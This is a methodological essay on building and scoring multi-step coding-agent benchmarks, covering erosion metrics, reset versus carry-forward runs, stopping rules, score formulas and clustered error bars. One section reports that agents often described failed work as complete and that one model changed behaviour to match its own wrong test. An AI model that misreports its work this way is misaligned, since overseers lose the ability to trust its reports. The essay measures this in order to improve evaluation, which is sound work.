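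In SlopCodeBench, the share of steps passing the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the average cost of a step more than doubled. Later steps may be harder whatever the state of the code, so these figures alone don't show that worsening code caused either change. An early post about the benchmark, *slop code bench*, did report that accumulated erosion held back progress.

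The full paper gives little support to the early claim. Orlanski and colleagues compared several measures of the code after one step with the pass rate and cost of the next:

| Measure of the code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Highest complexity of any function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion barely predicts whether the next step will pass. Line count better predicts both success and cost. Orlanski and colleagues tried nine versions of the erosion formula with different cutoffs and weights for length, and the best had a correlation of −0.136 with the pass rate.

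Correlations could hide a real effect, for example if harder problems lead agents to write better-organised code. The feedback experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the code's structure while the problems stayed the same. Removing nearly all the erosion did not help the agents pass more hidden tests, and may have made their results slightly worse. In a version that also reported which changed lines the agent's own tests had missed, erosion fell about as far, but the share of hidden tests passed after the final step was 1.7 percentage points lower on average, with an uncertainty interval from 3.6 points lower to 0.1 higher.

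Chapados and colleagues suspect that the benefits of simpler code appear only in much larger programs that agents extend for longer. That is plausible, but their experiment does not test it.

#### The same task on clean and messy code

*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* used larger codebases, of about 26,000 to 137,000 lines each. To make the six pairs described earlier, agents degraded three clean repositories and tidied three messy ones, running the tests to check that behaviour stayed the same. The study measured cleanliness by counting violations reported by SonarQube, a program that looks for problems in code without running it. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube.

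Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted each of the 33 tasks ten times on each version, 660 trials in all. Cleanliness made no real difference to the average pass rate, which was 91.3% on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code. But on the cleaner code the agent read 7% fewer tokens, wrote 8.5% fewer, and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

On the cleaner code, agents read 10.7% fewer tokens in tasks that spanned several modules, but slightly more in tasks centred on one very complex function or class. Of the 27 tasks meant to be sensitive to cleanliness, 16 needed fewer input tokens on the cleaner code and 11 needed more. Token counts also varied a lot between repeated trials of the same task, and the highest count in ten trials was typically about 2.5 times the lowest.

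Two of the tasks suggest why splitting functions helps only sometimes. In one Java library, the cleanup replaced two functions of several hundred lines with short ones that called about ten named helpers each. The agent could search for the helper it needed, and it read 35% fewer tokens. In another project, the cleanup added helpers around complex code but left that code unchanged. The agent had more places to look, and it read 8% more tokens. An erosion score would not reliably distinguish a helpful split from an unhelpful one.

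These results cover one model and single changes, so they do not show whether small reductions in token use add up over many steps. But they support recording each step's token count as well as its verdict, since poor structure may make steps use more tokens long before it causes a failure.

### How easily another agent can understand the code

Evaluators can also measure structure by giving the code to a new reader. In *BUILD-AND-FIND* (Lin, 2026), a builder agent writes a program from a specification. A finder agent then receives the code without the specification and answers 15 multiple-choice questions about the program's behaviour and design, such as how a web framework combines the components that process each request.

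Lin used two tasks, a small database and a small web framework, and 12 combinations of model and reasoning effort, each serving as both builder and finder. The finders answered 96.7% of the questions correctly on programs that compiled, and 97.2% when they saw only the questions, presumably because the right answers were also the usual engineering choices. The accuracy score therefore measures almost nothing about the code. In a small follow-up without answer options, finders answered 38 of 48 questions correctly with the code and 13 without it, so open questions are probably a better choice.

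Lin instead measures how much of the code a finder reads before getting every question right. At high effort, finders read on average 3% more of GPT-5.5's programs than of the easiest program for the same task. For the runner-up, GPT-5.4-mini, they read 32% more than of the easiest program. Finders agreed only moderately about which programs took the least reading, and models seemed to find code from their own family slightly easier to understand. The finders never had to change the code, so the study does not show whether programs that are easier to read are easier to extend.

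A staged evaluation could use this method after an architecture step. Once an agent has put the notes program's storage behind an interface, the evaluator could ask a new agent to read the code and say what a third back end would have to provide. The same reader should examine every agent's code, and the evaluator should record its answers and how much code it opened to find them.

### Choosing what to record after each step

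No single measure covers all of this. The notes program's second step moves storage into its own module, which can leave every function unchanged. Erosion and verbosity would then stay the same even though the agent followed the instruction. For that step, the import rules and simple counts, such as how many files contain storage code, are more informative.

Different measures can give conflicting results about which code is better. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) compares two architectures over a long series of changes, and its estimates using SlopCodeBench's erosion formula rank the architectures in the opposite order from its own structural metrics.

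A language model can judge qualities that are hard to put in a formula, such as whether names are clear or a split makes sense. Senior SWE-Bench, another Snorkel AI benchmark, reports a "tasteful" solve rate, and Ehrenberg (2026) describes replacing its single judge with a panel of models to stabilize the results. But a panel does not remove a bias that its members share. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review of code-quality research, reports that answer length distorts model judges' ratings, which is a particular problem when the code under review may be too long.

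For most staged evaluations, a reasonable minimum is to save the workspace after each step and record its total lines, total complexity, share of duplicated code, and erosion at several cutoffs. The evaluator should exclude test files and installed libraries. The reference solution should be measured the same way, because some growth is unavoidable as features accumulate. If erosion falls while total complexity stays the same, the agent has probably just split its functions into smaller ones, and someone needs to read the code to judge whether the split makes sense.

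## Choosing what the agent inherits from one step to the next

Every step after the first starts from earlier code, and the evaluation's author decides whether that code is the agent's own or the reference solution. Suppose an agent fails step 4 of the notes program because its tag search does not work with the database. Step 6 requires an export command that includes the tags. If the agent builds on its own faulty code, it may fail step 6 too, even though it could have written the export command correctly. If the author first replaces the agent's code with the reference solution, step 6 tests only the export command, and the result no longer shows whether the agent can build on its own earlier work.

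### What can happen after a failed step

| Rule | Where step 6 starts after a failure at step 4 | What the results measure |
|---|---|---|
| Carry forward | The agent's own code, with the fault unless the agent has repaired it | Sustained development, including recovery from mistakes |
| Stop at the first failure | The agent never reaches it, and steps 5 and 6 score zero | How long the agent keeps its program correct |
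| Report and repair | The agent's own code after another try at step 4 | Development with feedback |
| Reset | The reference solution for steps 1 to 5 | How well the agent handles step 6 on its own |

*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) uses a strict form of carrying forward. The sequence continues after a failed step, and the reference solution never enters the workspace. The evaluators copy in the hidden tests only after the agent stops, then remove them, so the agent doesn't inherit those either.

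In *EvoCode-Bench*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead stop at the first failure. They argue that any later result mixes the ability to carry out the new request with the ability to repair a broken program.

Nukrai and colleagues let each agent attempt all ten requests for a web application without telling it any test results. They then calculate from the saved results what it would have scored under different stopping rules, so they don't have to choose one rule. This works only because the agent never learns that it has failed, as knowing this could change what it does next. A run that stopped early can't be extended afterwards, so an author who has the resources should let every run finish.

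Showing agents their errors and letting them attempt a fix can raise their scores considerably. *SWE-Chain* (2026) asks agents to upgrade Python packages through successive releases, with 155 upgrades in 12 sequences. If an agent's code causes an error that stops tests from running, such as a failed import, the agent sees the error and gets one chance to fix it. This repair attempt raised the average share of upgrade tests passed from 39.7% to 44.8%. Precision, which falls when an agent breaks behaviour that used to work, rose from 54.0% to 65.4%. GLM-5.1 gained 10.6 percentage points on the upgrade tests, while Claude Opus 4.7 gained only 2.5. An evaluation that allows repairs may therefore show a smaller gap between models than one that doesn't.

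### Whether the conversation carries over

An agent can also inherit its conversation, meaning the text the model has read and written, including old instructions and the files it opened. If each step starts a new conversation, the agent has to work out its earlier decisions from the code.

*SWE-Chain* starts a new conversation for every upgrade. This avoids the summaries that harnesses use to shorten long conversations, which may distract the model, and it resembles how human developers often return to a project after time away. Deng and colleagues keep one conversation going instead. In the middle of a project, their agents needed a median of about 17% fewer turns than on the same milestones in isolation, apparently because they had already worked with the code.

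Other evidence on whether keeping or clearing the history works better is mixed. In *A-ProS* (2026), a system combining GPT-5 and DeepSeek solved 40.4% of programming problems when it kept its conversation between rounds of feedback, and 29.8% when the researchers cleared it. *RevengeBench* (2026) also found that clearing the history lowered results on a reverse-engineering task. In both studies, the agent kept working on the same problem, whereas a staged evaluation moves on to new requests.

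A long conversation can also keep an agent stuck on one part of a task. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes an agent rebuilding an existing program. After 8.2 hours, it spent most of the next hour checking syntax highlighting and passed no additional hidden tests. Two new sessions started from the same code and passed more tests within half an hour. They compared 37 and 22 features with the original program, while the old session compared 6. This was one resumed run on one project, and on two other projects the continued session kept improving.

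*Continual-ARC* (2026) tried both a new conversation for each job and a single conversation for a whole series of jobs, and concluded that the two setups measure different things. In the first setup, only what the harness saved to files carries over to the next job.

If the author resets the code between steps, starting a new conversation is safer, because the old one refers to files that no longer exist. A run that keeps the agent's own code should also use new conversations if it will be compared with the reset run.

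### How EvoCode-Bench compares own code with reference code

EvoCode-Bench gives models the same steps in both modes. Its 26 tasks have 5 to 15 steps each (the paper calls them rounds), for a total of 227. The guard tests are cumulative and check only the code's behaviour, not its structure. Shen and colleagues tested 13 models in one harness.

Later requests often change earlier ones. *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* describes a task in which the agent writes buildctl, a tool that builds the parts of a software project in the right order. Step 1 requires the tool to keep building unrelated parts when one fails. Step 5 reverses this, so that no new part starts after a failure, and requires an option to restore the old behaviour. The tests for handling failures change at that step, but the other earlier requirements still apply.

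The benchmark summarises the results in two scores. For MT@4, the agent builds on its own code in one continuous conversation, the run stops at the first failed step, and each model gets four attempts at each task. For SR, the evaluators install the reference solution for all earlier steps, and the model gets one attempt at the next step. With *N*ₜ steps in task *t*:

MT@4 = (1/26) Σₜ (1/*N*ₜ) Σᵢ maxₐ *r*ₜₐᵢ

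SR = (1/227) Σₜ Σᵢ *s*ₜᵢ

Here *r*ₜₐᵢ is 1 if attempt *a* passes step *i* and 0 otherwise, and *s*ₜᵢ is defined the same way for the single attempt from reference code. Suppose a model's four attempts at a ten-step task pass 2, 4, 4 and 7 steps before failing. The best attempt counts, so the model scores 7/10 for that task.

| Model | MT@4 (%) | SR (%) | Tasks completed in at least one attempt (%) |
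|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.0 | 76.7 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 38.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0 | 78.9 | 34.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 36.2 | 63.9 | 15.4 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 17.3 | 7.9 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.7 | 46.7 | 11.5 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 1.9 | 23.8 | 0.0 |

For every model except MiMo-V2.5-Pro, SR is 22 to 40 points higher than MT@4. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on SR but third on MT@4.

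Shen and colleagues also sort the tasks into four engineering activities. The averages below cover all 13 models:

| Activity | What the agent does | Tasks | Average MT@4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Builds a system piece by piece | 13 | 25.3 |
| Specification evolution | Adapts the code after a core assumption changes | 3 | 21.8 |
| Review | Improves qualities such as speed and security | 5 | 29.6 |
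| Migration | Moves an old system to a new style and keeps it compatible | 5 | 23.3 |

These categories don't match organisation, architecture and functionality. Construction mixes architecture with functionality, and migration is only loosely related to organisation. The categories also describe whole tasks rather than single steps, and MT@4 scores every step after a failure as zero, whatever kind of work it required. The small differences between the averages are therefore weak evidence of which kind of work is hardest.

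### What the gap between the scores shows

Comparing the two modes is a good way to separate a step's difficulty from damage done in earlier steps, because the model, instruction and tests stay the same. If a model usually passes a step when starting from reference code but usually fails it when starting from its own, the step is within its ability and something in its earlier work probably caused the failures. This comparison isn't possible in an evaluation without a reset baseline, such as Multi-step SWE.

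Shen and colleagues conclude that accumulated damage causes most of the decline in MT@4. From step 3 to step 8, MT@4 falls from 26.9% to 15.8%, while SR stays between 52% and 57%. They also report that models starting from reference code could solve 57.0% of the steps they had failed under MT@4. However, the stopping rule makes both findings much weaker evidence than they seem.

#### The effect of stopping

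Once an attempt fails, it scores zero on every later step, so MT@4 for a fixed set of tasks can only stay level or fall from step to step. It would fall even if earlier code had no effect on later work. The published rates can be converted into counts for the first five steps, which every task has. Thirteen models and 26 tasks make 338 combinations:

| Step | MT@4 (%) | Combinations that passed | Share of those that passed the previous step |
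|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.7 | 158 | – |
| 2 | 36.4 | 123 | 78% |
| 3 | 26.9 | 91 | 74% |
| 4 | 22.8 | 77 | 85% |
| 5 | 21.3 | 72 | 94% |

Of the combinations that reached step 5, 94% passed it, compared with 52–57% when starting from reference code. The combinations that got that far were mostly stronger models on easier tasks, and some had several attempts, so the gap doesn't show that building on one's own code helps. However, the high pass rate means that the falling MT@4 curve is not evidence that later steps became harder.

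The stopping rule also limits how much damage an agent can inherit. An agent reaches step 5 only if its code passed all the cumulative tests at step 4, so any remaining damage must be something those tests missed, such as a bug or an awkward design.

The 57.0% figure has a related problem, since the 21,234 failed steps behind it evidently include repeated or resumed runs and must also include steps that no agent attempted. Thirteen models making four attempts at each of 227 steps could produce only 11,804 results. At step 7, for example, the analysis counts 2,931 failures, but the logs show only 699 passes at step 6, so most of those failures must be automatic zeros.

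For a step that the agent never attempted, a pass from reference code shows only that the step was feasible. The average SR across the 13 models is about 51%, so 57% is close to what a nearly random selection of steps would give. Step 1 provides a baseline because neither mode has inherited anything yet, and 15.0% of the failures there were on steps that the same model passed in its SR run, presumably by chance. A better analysis would take only the step at which each attempt failed and compare several new attempts starting from the agent's code with several starting from the reference code.

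#### Attempts, weighting and ranking

MT@4 takes the best of four attempts, while SR allows only one. Shen and colleagues correctly reply that this favours MT@4, so it cannot explain why SR is higher. MT@4 is higher at step 1, but SR is higher from step 2 onward. Shen and colleagues take this reversal as a sign that accumulated damage outweighs the extra attempts, but the automatic zeros could also produce it.

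The scores also weight the tasks differently. MT@4 counts every task equally, whereas SR counts every step equally, so a 15-step task has three times the weight of a 5-step task. Longer tasks have lower MT@4 scores on average, so weighting by steps would probably widen the gap.

The change in ranking is less certain than the gap. Claude Opus 4.6 leads Opus 4.7 on SR by 2.2 points, or five of the 227 steps, and each model attempted each step once. A second run could easily reverse their order.

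MiMo-V2.5-Pro is the only model whose MT@4 is higher than its SR. Shen and colleagues attribute this largely to its early failures, since 60% of its failed MT@4 runs stopped at step 1. This is unconvincing, because early failures lower MT@4 and so should make SR the higher score. Its SR is the unusual result, at 7.9% (about 18 steps), while every other model scored at least 23.8%. The model may be poor at extending other people's code, as Shen and colleagues also suggest. A technical fault is also possible, because it was the only model connected through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models.

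#### Someone else's design

A reset changes the design of the code as well as its correctness. Whoever wrote the reference solution usually knows what later steps will require, and may have built a storage interface that already suits them. Part of the gap may therefore come from that convenient design rather than from problems in the agent's own code. A reset can also make a step harder, because the agent has to understand code it didn't write.

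The hidden tests can also favour the reference design, as they did in the 14 sequences that Cuadron and Gupta dropped. In a comparison of the two modes, this fault looks exactly like inherited damage.

Finally, the MT@4 agent inherits a long conversation, and length alone could make it less reliable. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) shows how to check this with a small model that makes successive tool calls. In chains of six calls, it made 21 errors on the first call and up to 40 on each later call when it continued from its own mistakes. When the experiment supplied a correct history of the same length, errors stayed near 20 throughout. The earlier mistakes caused most of the decline in that experiment, but nobody has run the same check on EvoCode-Bench.

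#### What the failures looked like

More direct evidence comes from the failures that did occur. A language model examined the test output and other records for each failed step that an agent had attempted, and the authors reviewed its labels. There are five:

- **Missed active requirement:** the code does not do something that the current or an earlier instruction requires.
- **Environment or tooling failure:** a problem such as a broken build prevents the tests from checking the behaviour.
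- **Regression:** a later edit breaks something that worked.
- **Stale superseded behaviour:** the program still does something that a later instruction replaced.
- **Context loss:** the agent ignores earlier decisions, files or corrections that it needed.

Missed requirements account for 87–90% of failures among weak, middling and strong models. Regressions account for only 2.4% of failures on steps that extend the program and 11.2% on steps that correct earlier behaviour. Where a request contradicts an earlier one, stale behaviour accounts for 14.9% of failures. *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* calls regressions "the real bottleneck", but these figures don't support that.

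A poor earlier design can also lead an agent to miss a requirement, so inherited code may have a larger effect than the labels show. But the labels provide little evidence that most agents stopped because they had broken their own earlier work.

### A comparison without a stopping rule

Deng and colleagues also compare the two modes but let the agent continue after a failure. Their score combines the share of new tests passed with a penalty for regressions. Leading models scored over 80% when each milestone started from the original developers' code, but the best score was 38.03% when they built on their own earlier code. On scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

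This decline is better evidence of inherited damage than the EvoCode-Bench curves because automatic zeros can't explain it. For Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers also followed each broken test through the later milestones and found that failures carried over from earlier work made up a growing share of the total. All the models kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate, so the main problem was that regressions accumulated.

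The size of the gap is still uncertain. While preparing the benchmark, annotators had a strong agent attempt each milestone from the developers' code, looked at the tests it failed, and added missing information to the instructions. They repeated this until leading models scored about 80–90%, which partly explains the high score from the developers' code. They also ran the whole sequence to find gaps in the instructions, but did not aim for a similar score there. Because every milestone's score includes tests of old behaviour, a single unrepaired regression can also lower the sequence score many times.

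### Choosing between the modes

To compare kinds of work, the author should reset the code before each step. Every agent then starts the organisation step with the same untidy storage code, and a failure at the architecture step cannot affect the functionality step after it. If a second complete solution exists, the author can run some steps from each to see how much the results depend on the starting design.

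One exception is the later request for a third back end, which tests the architecture indirectly. This step has to start from the agent's own code, because a reset would replace the design being tested.

To measure sustained development, the author should carry the agent's code forward, let the run continue after failures, and save the workspace before every step. Afterwards, the author can still calculate a score that stops at the first failure, provided the agent received no test results.

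Either mode can be expensive:

- Shen and colleagues used about 24.4 billion tokens for their own-code runs alone, without counting the SR runs.
- Deng and colleagues put one complete evaluation at about $500 with a model such as Claude Opus 4.5. Average costs per project ranged from $3.57 with MiniMax M2.5 to $114.96 with Gemini 3 Pro.
- In *SWE-Chain*, one sequence of upgrades cost $9.51 on average with MiniMax-M2.7 and $150.39 with Claude Opus 4.7, or about $1,800 for all 12.
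- Nukrai and colleagues spent between $0.12 and $14.40 per application, depending on the model.

Running both modes roughly doubles the number of steps, but repeating a reset step takes less work. Ten more attempts at step 6 take ten steps if each attempt starts from reference code, compared with sixty if the agent starts from step 1 each time. Reset steps can also run at the same time, because none has to wait for another.

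An author who can't run both modes in full can carry the code forward once and then select a few steps for closer comparison. For each selected step, the author runs several attempts from the agent's saved workspace and the same number from the reference solution, each in a new conversation. The selection should include steps that the agent passed. If it contained only failures, some would pass the second time by luck, and the author would wrongly attribute that improvement to the reference code.

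## Turning step results into scores

A run through the notes program produces six verdicts, one per step. To compare agents, the author has to summarize these verdicts in a few numbers, and the choice of numbers can determine which agent looks better.

### Score definitions and two invented agents

Let *n* be the number of steps, and let *rᵢ* be 1 if an agent passes step *i* and 0 if it fails. Suppose agent A passes steps 1, 2 and 3 of the notes program, while agent B passes steps 1, 4 and 5.

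| Score | Formula | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps passed | *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *rₙ* | 0 | 0 |
| Fraction passed | (1/*n*) Σᵢ *rᵢ* | 3/6 | 3/6 |
| Unbroken run from the start | (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*r*₁ × … × *rᵢ*) | 3/6 | 1/6 |
| Pass rate after a pass | Σᵢ *rᵢ*₋₁*rᵢ* / Σᵢ *rᵢ*₋₁ | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Pass rate after a failure | Σᵢ (1 − *rᵢ*₋₁)*rᵢ* / Σᵢ (1 − *rᵢ*₋₁) | 0/2 | 1/2 |
| Functionality (steps 1, 4 and 6) | (1/*nₖ*) Σ *rᵢ* over steps of kind *k* | 1/3 | 2/3 |
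| Organisation (steps 2 and 5) | same | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Architecture (step 3) | same | 1/1 | 0/1 |

In the formula for the unbroken run, each product is 1 until the first failure and 0 from then on, so the sum counts the steps before that failure. The sums for the two conditional rates start at step 2, because step 1 has no previous step. In the last three rows, *nₖ* is the number of steps of kind *k*.

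Both agents pass half the steps and neither completes the program, so they tie on the first two scores. The other scores show that A kept its program correct for longer and that only B passed a step right after failing one.

*FeatureArc* calls the unbroken run "prefix depth". Its continuation rate is a stricter version of the pass rate after a pass, counting a step only if the agent has passed every earlier one. A's continuation rate is 2/3 and B's is 0/1, because B's steps after its failure at step 2 don't count. Other scores also account for how much help an agent needed. One example is the feedback-discounted score in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, which separates models tied on final success.

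The unbroken run depends on the order of the steps, which is partly arbitrary. Separating the command parser (step 5) requires only step 1, so the author could have asked for it second. If the agents passed and failed the same requests as before, A's run would shrink from three steps to one and B's would grow from one to two, putting B ahead. *CodeFlowBench* (2025), which has models build programs function by function, records the turn at which a model fails. It also records how many levels of the dependency graph the model got through, because functions on the same level can come in any order.

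### Grading rules that allow B's pattern

If the run stops at the first failure, as in the multi-step score that Shen and colleagues use, B gets credit only for step 1, so its total falls to 1/6 while A keeps its 3/6.

If the author resets the code before each step, B's pattern can easily occur, because step 4 starts from a working storage interface whatever B did at step 3. The unbroken run then means little, since no step builds on the agent's earlier work.

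If B carries its own code forward and the tests are cumulative, B can produce the pattern only if it repairs the faults from steps 2 and 3 by the end of step 4. If the tests aren't cumulative, B can pass step 4 with those faults still in the code. For example, the search test for step 4 can't catch a program that always uses the text file, so B's 2/3 for functionality might include a step that it didn't really complete. Orlanski and colleagues' strict score would catch this fault, but their isolated score would not.

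### Why one or two steps per kind are too few

Two equally good agents would often produce by chance the contrast in the last three rows of the table, where A looks strong at architecture and B at functionality. If each had a 50% chance of passing the architecture step, one would pass and the other fail half the time. If each also had a 50% chance on each of the three functionality steps, their functionality scores would differ 69% of the time.

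A 95% interval gives the range of true pass rates that reasonably fit a result. For A's 1 out of 1 in architecture, it runs from 2.5% to 100%, and for B's 2 out of 3 in functionality, from 9% to 99%. The usual formula for the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed pass rate and *n* is the number of results. It gives zero for A's architecture score, even though one success can't prove that A never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against error bars of this kind for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points.

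School and university exams have the same problem when they report separate scores for parts of a test. Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, show that each of these scores must be based on enough questions and be sufficiently distinct from the others. Several exams in use report scores that don't meet these requirements.

A staged evaluation needs roughly 30 independent steps of a given kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between pass rates of 1/3 and 2/3. Published profiles can rest on much less evidence. In EvoCode-Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 leads on construction and review, GPT-5.5 on migration, and Claude Opus 4.6 on specification evolution. Only three tasks determine the specification-evolution score, and Shen and colleagues advise against treating these results as stable rankings.

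### Multi-step SWE

Multi-step SWE, which Zeng and colleagues published in November 2026, shows how far these scores can diverge. It has 69 tasks with a total of 574 steps, an average of 8.3 per task. Each step is a large request with a time limit of two to four hours. The tasks use nine programming languages and fall into four families:

| Family | Tasks | What each step asks for | Average steps per task | Runs that passed every step (%) |
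|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | 18 | Make another part of a library faster without changing its output | 6.3 | 15.0 |
| Migration | 13 | Move an old program to a newer language version or framework, with its behaviour unchanged | 8.5 | 13.9 |
| Feature implementation | 18 | Add the capabilities of a project's later release | 10.8 | 5.1 |
| Version upgrade | 20 | Implement the next version of a standard or tool | 7.8 | 2.9 |

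The agent builds on its own code throughout, and most tasks require it to keep a handoff note in the workspace. After each step, a grader scores the code 1 or 0. Most graders also recheck behaviour from earlier steps. The run continues after a failure, so an agent can recover and produce a pattern like B's.

Zeng and colleagues ran nine models four times on every task, for a total of 2,484 runs:

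| Model | Steps passed (%) | Runs that passed every step (%), with 95% interval | Tasks solved in at least one of four runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8 | 18.5 (11.6–25.7) | 31.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.1 | 17.8 (9.8–26.1) | 24.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40.1 | 10.1 (5.8–15.2) | 27.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37.7 | 10.1 (5.1–15.9) | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.7 | 6.9 (2.9–12.0) | 15.9 |
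| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35.8 | 6.5 (2.9–10.9) | 15.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 24.4 | 4.0 (1.1–7.6) | 8.7 |
| MiMo 2.6 Pro | 22.1 | 2.9 (0.4–6.5) | 5.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 13.9 | 1.4 (0.0–4.0) | 2.9 |

Claude Opus 5.5 passes more than half of its steps but completes fewer than one run in five. On 38 of the tasks, no model completes a single run. The choice of score also affects the ranking, since Fable 5.1 completes more runs than Gemini 4 Argon, but Gemini solves more tasks at least once.

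The task families that leave behaviour unchanged have the highest completion rates. The difference may not come only from the kind of work, because all the optimisation and migration tasks start from an existing codebase, while most of the others start from an empty or skeleton workspace. Optimisation tasks are also the shortest, so an agent has fewer chances to fail. But length can't explain the low rate for version upgrades, which have fewer steps on average than migrations.

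#### How the results change along a task

Averaged over all models, the share of steps passed falls from 40.7% in the first fifth of a task to 27.8% in the last fifth. The share of runs with no failure so far falls from 34.9% to 9.0%. Like MT@4, this second figure can only fall, so it exaggerates the decline.

In one task, for example, agents write a tool that processes transactions for the cryptocurrency Ethereum and update it through 14 versions of Ethereum's rules. Of the 36 runs, 15 passed the first step, 3 passed the thirteenth, 6 passed the last, and only 3 passed all 14. At least three runs therefore passed the last step after failing the one before it.

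Across the whole benchmark, agents pass a step 70.2% of the time after passing the previous one, but only 14.1% of the time after failing it. This gap doesn't prove that one failure causes the next. Pooling the results would create a gap even if no step affected another, because strong models on easy tasks pass many steps in a row and weak models on hard tasks fail many in a row.

*FeatureArc* removes part of this effect by comparing agents only on the same step of the same task. Agents that had passed the previous step passed the tests of new behaviour 72.6% of the time, compared with 29.0% for those that had failed it. Differences in task difficulty can't explain this gap, but differences between the agents may still explain some of it.

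In Multi-step SWE, an agent can fail a step even when its code works. To pass an optimisation step, the code must give the correct output and achieve a greater speed-up than the reference solution. In 88.2% of failed optimisation steps, the output was correct but the code was too slow, so the next step started from a working library.

#### Why the agent's own report is not a score

An evaluator might hope to run fewer guard tests by relying on an agent's report at the end of each step. To test how informative these reports are, Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 read and label the final messages from 2,157 steps without being told which model had done the work or whether it had passed. When it labelled 209 of the steps again, the new labels matched the originals 94.5% of the time.

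In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the work as complete and named no problem. In another 26% it named a failing test or missing feature but stopped anyway, typically with about an hour left. In only 3% did it give the time limit as a reason for stopping, and the remaining 19% had no final report.

Agents pass about 35% of all steps and 43% of the steps they report as complete without naming a problem, so such a report adds little information. It is more useful from some models than others. Claude Opus 5.5 passes 57% of all its steps and 74% of those it reports this way, while for Grok 4.7 the rates are 14% and 18%.

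Session length is no better as a signal. When the same model passed a step in some runs and failed it in others, the passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long.

These reports are unreliable partly because agents test their work against their own reading of the instructions. When building mail software, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the argument order of a command to match a test it had written, although the official specification in its workspace gave the correct order. An evaluator who counted the agent's own passing tests would have scored this mistake as a success.

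### Whether more steps give a finer measurement

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 completed nearly the same share of runs, 18.5% and 17.8%, but differ by 7.7 percentage points on steps passed. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol tie on completed runs and differ by 2.4 points on steps passed, though a gap that small may be due to chance.

Bits can also measure this detail, as they did for the single verdict discussed at the start. The nine models complete 8.7% of their runs on average, so a verdict on the whole run provides about 0.43 bits. A single step, passed 35% of the time, provides 0.94 bits on its own. Each later step adds only about 0.69 bits on average, because the previous result makes it partly predictable. An eight-step run therefore provides at most about 5.8 bits, less than the 7.5 bits from eight independent steps but more than ten times as much as the single verdict.

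That helps describe what happened in a run, but it doesn't make the average score ten times as precise, because the steps of a task tend to pass or fail together.

#### How strongly results cluster

If Claude Opus 5.5 had a 56.8% chance of passing every step, independently of the others, it would complete a task of average length

0.568⁸·³ ≈ 0.9%

of the time. Short tasks are much easier to complete than long ones, so using the actual length of each task raises the figure to 2.1%. The real rate is 18.5%. Passes must therefore cluster in some tasks and failures in others.

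Dependence between neighbouring steps seems to explain only part of this. Suppose an average model passes the first step about 40% of the time, and each later step 70.2% of the time when it has passed the one before. With the benchmark's task lengths, it would complete about 4.5% of its runs, roughly half the observed average of 8.7%. Lasting differences between tasks and between models presumably explain much of the rest.

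#### The effective number of observations

Medical researchers face the same problem when they assign whole clinics to a treatment, because patients at one clinic tend to resemble each other. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients* gives the standard correction for such trials. For a staged evaluation with *n* steps in total and *m* steps per task, the effective number of observations is

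*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between steps of the same task. If *r* is 0, every step counts as a full observation. If *r* is 1, all the steps of a task share the same result, and each task counts only once. With 574 steps, 8.3 steps per task and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the calculation is

574 / (1 + 7.3 × 0.3) ≈ 180

With one run per task, the standard error of Claude Opus 5.5's step pass rate would then be about 3.7 percentage points, instead of the 2.1 points that 574 independent steps would give.

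Zeng and colleagues don't report *r*, but their pooled results suggest that 0.3 is reasonable. Steps passed 70.2% of the time after a pass and 14.1% after a failure, which implies a correlation of about 0.56 between neighbouring steps. If the correlation weakens with distance, to 0.56² for steps two apart and so on, it averages about 0.26 over all pairs of steps in an eight-step task. The value for a single model could be higher or lower, because this calculation pools all nine models and ignores lasting differences in difficulty between tasks.

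The formula also shows that adding tasks improves the precision of the overall score much more than splitting the same tasks into more steps. If each of the 69 tasks had twice as many steps and *r* stayed at 0.3, the effective number would rise only from 180 to about 202, and no number of extra steps could raise it above 69/0.3 = 230. Doubling the number of tasks instead would double it to 360. Extra steps are still a good way to locate failures.

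### Error bars from resampling tasks

Error bars must account for this clustering. Suppose an agent attempts ten projects of six steps each and passes every step in five projects and none in the other five, for a pass rate of 50%. Treating all 60 steps as independent gives a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, but there are really only ten independent results, which give a standard error of 15.8 points.

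The author can get suitable error bars by resampling whole tasks, a form of the method called the bootstrap:

1. Draw as many tasks as the evaluation contains, at random and with replacement, so that some tasks appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all the steps and runs of each task together, and calculate the score from the drawn tasks.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. *FeatureArc* uses 4,000 repetitions.
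4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting scores.

Drawing individual steps instead of tasks would break up the clusters and make the range too narrow. Zeng and colleagues resampled tasks to get their intervals.

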